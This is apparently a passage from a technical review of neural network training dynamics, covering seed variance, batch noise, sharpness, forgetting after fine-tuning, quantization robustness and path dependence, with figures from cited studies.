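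The distribution of training loss across the 80 language model runs had a single smooth peak, but the runs split into two groups by accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Scoring answers as right or wrong did not create this split, because it also appeared in the loss on those questions.

Model size and training data changed how many runs succeeded. With the same mixture, every run of a model three times as large did about as well as guessing or better. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds an explanation based on the runs of van der Wal and colleagues. In those runs, abilities emerged suddenly and at random during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task depends on. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point.

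These experiments all varied the seed at a fixed batch size. They show that equally noisy runs can fork, but not whether batch noise changes the share of runs that take each branch.

Measuring such a change would require many runs. Suppose an ability appears in 50% of runs with small batches and 70% of runs with large ones. With 80 runs of each kind, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, enough to notice. With three pairs of runs, as in the function-distance test on C4, we couldn't distinguish it from the variation between seeds.

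### Where the seed hardly matters

Differences between seeds matter much less in ordinary image classification. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Those runs had done well on particular images by chance and were not better classifiers.

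The spread is about what independent errors would produce. If a share εᵢ of the runs gets image i wrong, and an error on one image says nothing about errors on others, the variance of the error rate on n images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between runs. The estimate for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet was 0.034 points.

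Although no network is better overall, they don't all make the same errors. Earlier research that Jordan cites found that two independently trained classifiers disagree about as often as each is wrong, which here would be on 5% to 6% of images.

#### A limit on forks between seeds

The function-distance test can miss a fork if quiet runs already split between two solutions. The independence of errors in Jordan's data also helps address this weakness, because such a split would make the errors correlated.

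Suppose that runs in group A classify each of two images correctly with a probability d above the overall average, and runs in group B with a probability d below it. Within each group, errors on the two images are independent. The share of all runs that get both images right is then d² higher than it would be if the errors were independent across all runs. For d = 0.2, the difference is four percentage points.

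Jordan found only five pairs of test images, out of roughly 50 million, that deviated from independence by more than two points. If the runs split evenly into two groups, the split could therefore have shifted the probability by more than 14 points in each direction on at most three images, since four such images would form six pairs. A large fork between two kinds of solution is very unlikely in this network, but many small forks, each affecting a few images, would fit the data.

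#### Exceptions

Seeds affected accuracy more when the test images differed from the training images. On a set of sketches, the accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers varied by 0.257 points, over seven times as much as on ordinary photographs. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results on addition and grammar, where the test also depended on something the training data did not determine.

Fine-tuning can be unstable too. Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, and the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy across runs was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base.

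Doubling the step size from its best value increased the variance in true accuracy about fivefold and lowered the average. It also doubled the noise ratio η/B, so we can't tell whether the noise or the larger steps caused the extra variance.

### Equal pretraining loss, different usefulness

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model to other tasks, and two models that predict text equally well may not adapt equally well. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They generated the text with a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits words), or an existing language model limited to 2,000 common tokens.

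Their models learned to fill in missing words. Liu and colleagues then tested what the models had learned about the hidden structure of the text, such as the grammatical category behind a passage. In most of these tests, they froze the model and trained only a simple linear classifier on its internal activations. They found three ways to change the results with almost no change in pretraining loss:

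- **Training for longer.** After the loss had leveled off, further training raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden Markov text.
- **Using a larger model.** Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones were up to 6.9 points more accurate.
- **Changing the objective.** They added a second objective designed to make the activations less useful. The loss was 3.206 instead of 3.204, but accuracy on one task fell from 49.2% to 42.3%.

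They also trained a linear classifier directly on the correct probabilities for every missing word, which amounts to using a model with perfect predictions and no other internal structure. Accuracy on the same task was 39.7%, lower than with the normally trained model, even though that model's predictions were slightly worse. A network's intermediate computations can therefore matter as much as its predictions.

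Flatter models did better in these comparisons. On another task, the normally trained model had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model with the added objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

#### What batch noise could contribute

None of these comparisons varied batch noise, since every model used AdamW and batches of 4,096. Liu and colleagues connect their findings to noise through a theorem about SGD on fresh data. The theorem uses the drift described earlier, along a valley.

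The theorem relies on the fact that, for cross-entropy loss, the covariance of the gradient from one example equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities are exactly right. For example, suppose a model predicts that a biased coin will land heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the model's only weight. The gradient with respect to z is p − 1 for heads and p for tails. If p is correct, the variance of this gradient is p(1 − p), which is also the second derivative of the loss.

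Reducing gradient fluctuations is then the same as reducing the Hessian trace, so SGD drifts toward flatter minima at a rate proportional to 1/B, even without added label noise.

With cross-entropy and exactly correct probabilities, gradient fluctuation and sharpness coincide however unequal the noise is. This bears on Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unequal predictability in language might lead SGD to sharper solutions, as unequal label noise did with squared error. But real language models never reach the lowest possible loss, and the theorem covers plain SGD with very small steps, not AdamW. At the same step size, training with a batch of 4,096 would also drift 4,096 times more slowly per step than training with a batch of one, so the theorem does not show that noise caused the improvements in the experiments.

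If batch noise has this effect in practice, a noisy and a noiseless run could produce models that make identical predictions but differ in how useful they are for other tasks.

### Forgetting and rounding

Watts and colleagues, whose work on fine-tuning came up earlier, explain the link between sharpness and forgetting with a quadratic approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, and the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero, that loss rises by about

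½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian. A change of length 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10 raises the loss by 0.05, and one in a direction with curvature 20 raises it by 0.1. In their experiments, this formula usually overestimated the damage, but models with less curvature along the direction of fine-tuning did forget less.

The same reasoning applies to quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values so that a model needs less memory. With four bits per weight, there are only 16 values.

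Watts and colleagues found that the end of pretraining has a large influence. For a model with 60 million weights, lowering the step size over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave a better trade-off between learning to write code and forgetting ordinary text.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimization on an existing model with a billion weights, using it only for a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The resulting model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the 43.2 of a model trained the usual way in that stage. But its score fell 31% less than the other model's after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less after rounding to four bits. They note in their conclusion that it did not forget less after fine-tuning on music data.

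#### Two ways to remove scatter

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured rounding errors throughout the training of several openly released language models. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from rounding them to four bits stayed about the same for most of the 11-trillion-token run. When the step size began to fall, the loss dropped and the damage rose sharply.

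The same effect appeared in models with 160 million weights. Runs on 10 to 100 billion tokens all had similar rounding errors after the step size fell, so the amount of text was not the main cause of the errors. The Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace both rose sharply as the step size fell. Of two runs with similar losses, the one with a peak step size of 0.003 was also less affected by rounding than the one with 0.001.

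Averaging the weights from several late points of a run also removes scatter, without requiring smaller steps. The averaged models had a slightly higher loss than models whose step size had decayed, but after rounding to three bits, they had a lower loss than all the decayed models. Both methods bring a run closer to the valley floor, but in places with different curvature.

This complicates the usual view that lowering the step size only removes scatter. The switching test removes scatter in a third way, by enlarging the batch, which raises the question of whether that has other effects too. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied the step size, its schedule, weight decay and averaging, but not the batch size.

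Sharpness does not always rise when the step size falls. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) continued training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, with and without a decaying step size. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even seemed to decrease slightly. The paper suggests that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is another paper on the step-size schedule, and comparing schedules does not isolate batch noise.

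A link to batch noise is plausible, since Cattaneo and Shigida found that batch size influenced how Adam's settings affected sharpness during pretraining. One could test this directly by pretraining models with different batch sizes at the same step size, bringing them to the same loss and noise level, and comparing how much they forget.

### Path dependence

AI safety researchers discuss such hidden differences as path dependence. A training process is highly path dependent if small changes in how training proceeds can greatly change the final model's behavior, especially on inputs unlike its training data. The golden path hypothesis implies that the strength of the batch noise does not matter much in online training, but it allows the final model to depend strongly on other details, such as the order in which it learns different skills.

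Path dependence matters to these researchers because it affects whether intermediate stages of training help predict how a model will generalize. Suppose developers can only check a model's honesty while the model is still fairly simple. If the mechanisms it learns early persist, the check still applies to the finished model, and a correction made then is likely to last. If later training replaces those mechanisms, the check and the correction may both become useless.

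High path dependence also has disadvantages. Two companies could follow nearly the same training recipe and end up with models that behave differently. A model's behavior would also be harder to predict from a general principle, such as a preference for simple solutions, because it would depend on what the model learned first.

In the image classifiers studied by Frankle and colleagues, a run's early state predicted where it would end better than another run with the same settings did. Separate runs diverged from the start, but copies of a network made after a few per cent of training usually ended in the same connected region.

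Language models seem harder to predict from the middle of a run. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of each run's weights to summarize it as a sequence of five states, then predicted final accuracy from that sequence. For the 410-million-weight models, the complete sequence predicted accuracy well, but a partial one was reliable only from about step 120,000 of 143,000. In hindsight, the two poor runs had departed from the usual sequence long before their scores fell. A check at the halfway point could also miss an ability that appears suddenly later.

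In the theoretical paper *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) modeled the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that if the weights settle into a stable distribution locally, it resembles a tempered Bayesian posterior. Such a distribution favors weights according to how well they fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand, with an adjustable emphasis on the fit. The route to those weights would not matter, except that SGD may be unable to reach some regions. Within a region, late training could erase the effects of earlier steps, but which region SGD ends up in could still depend on early training.
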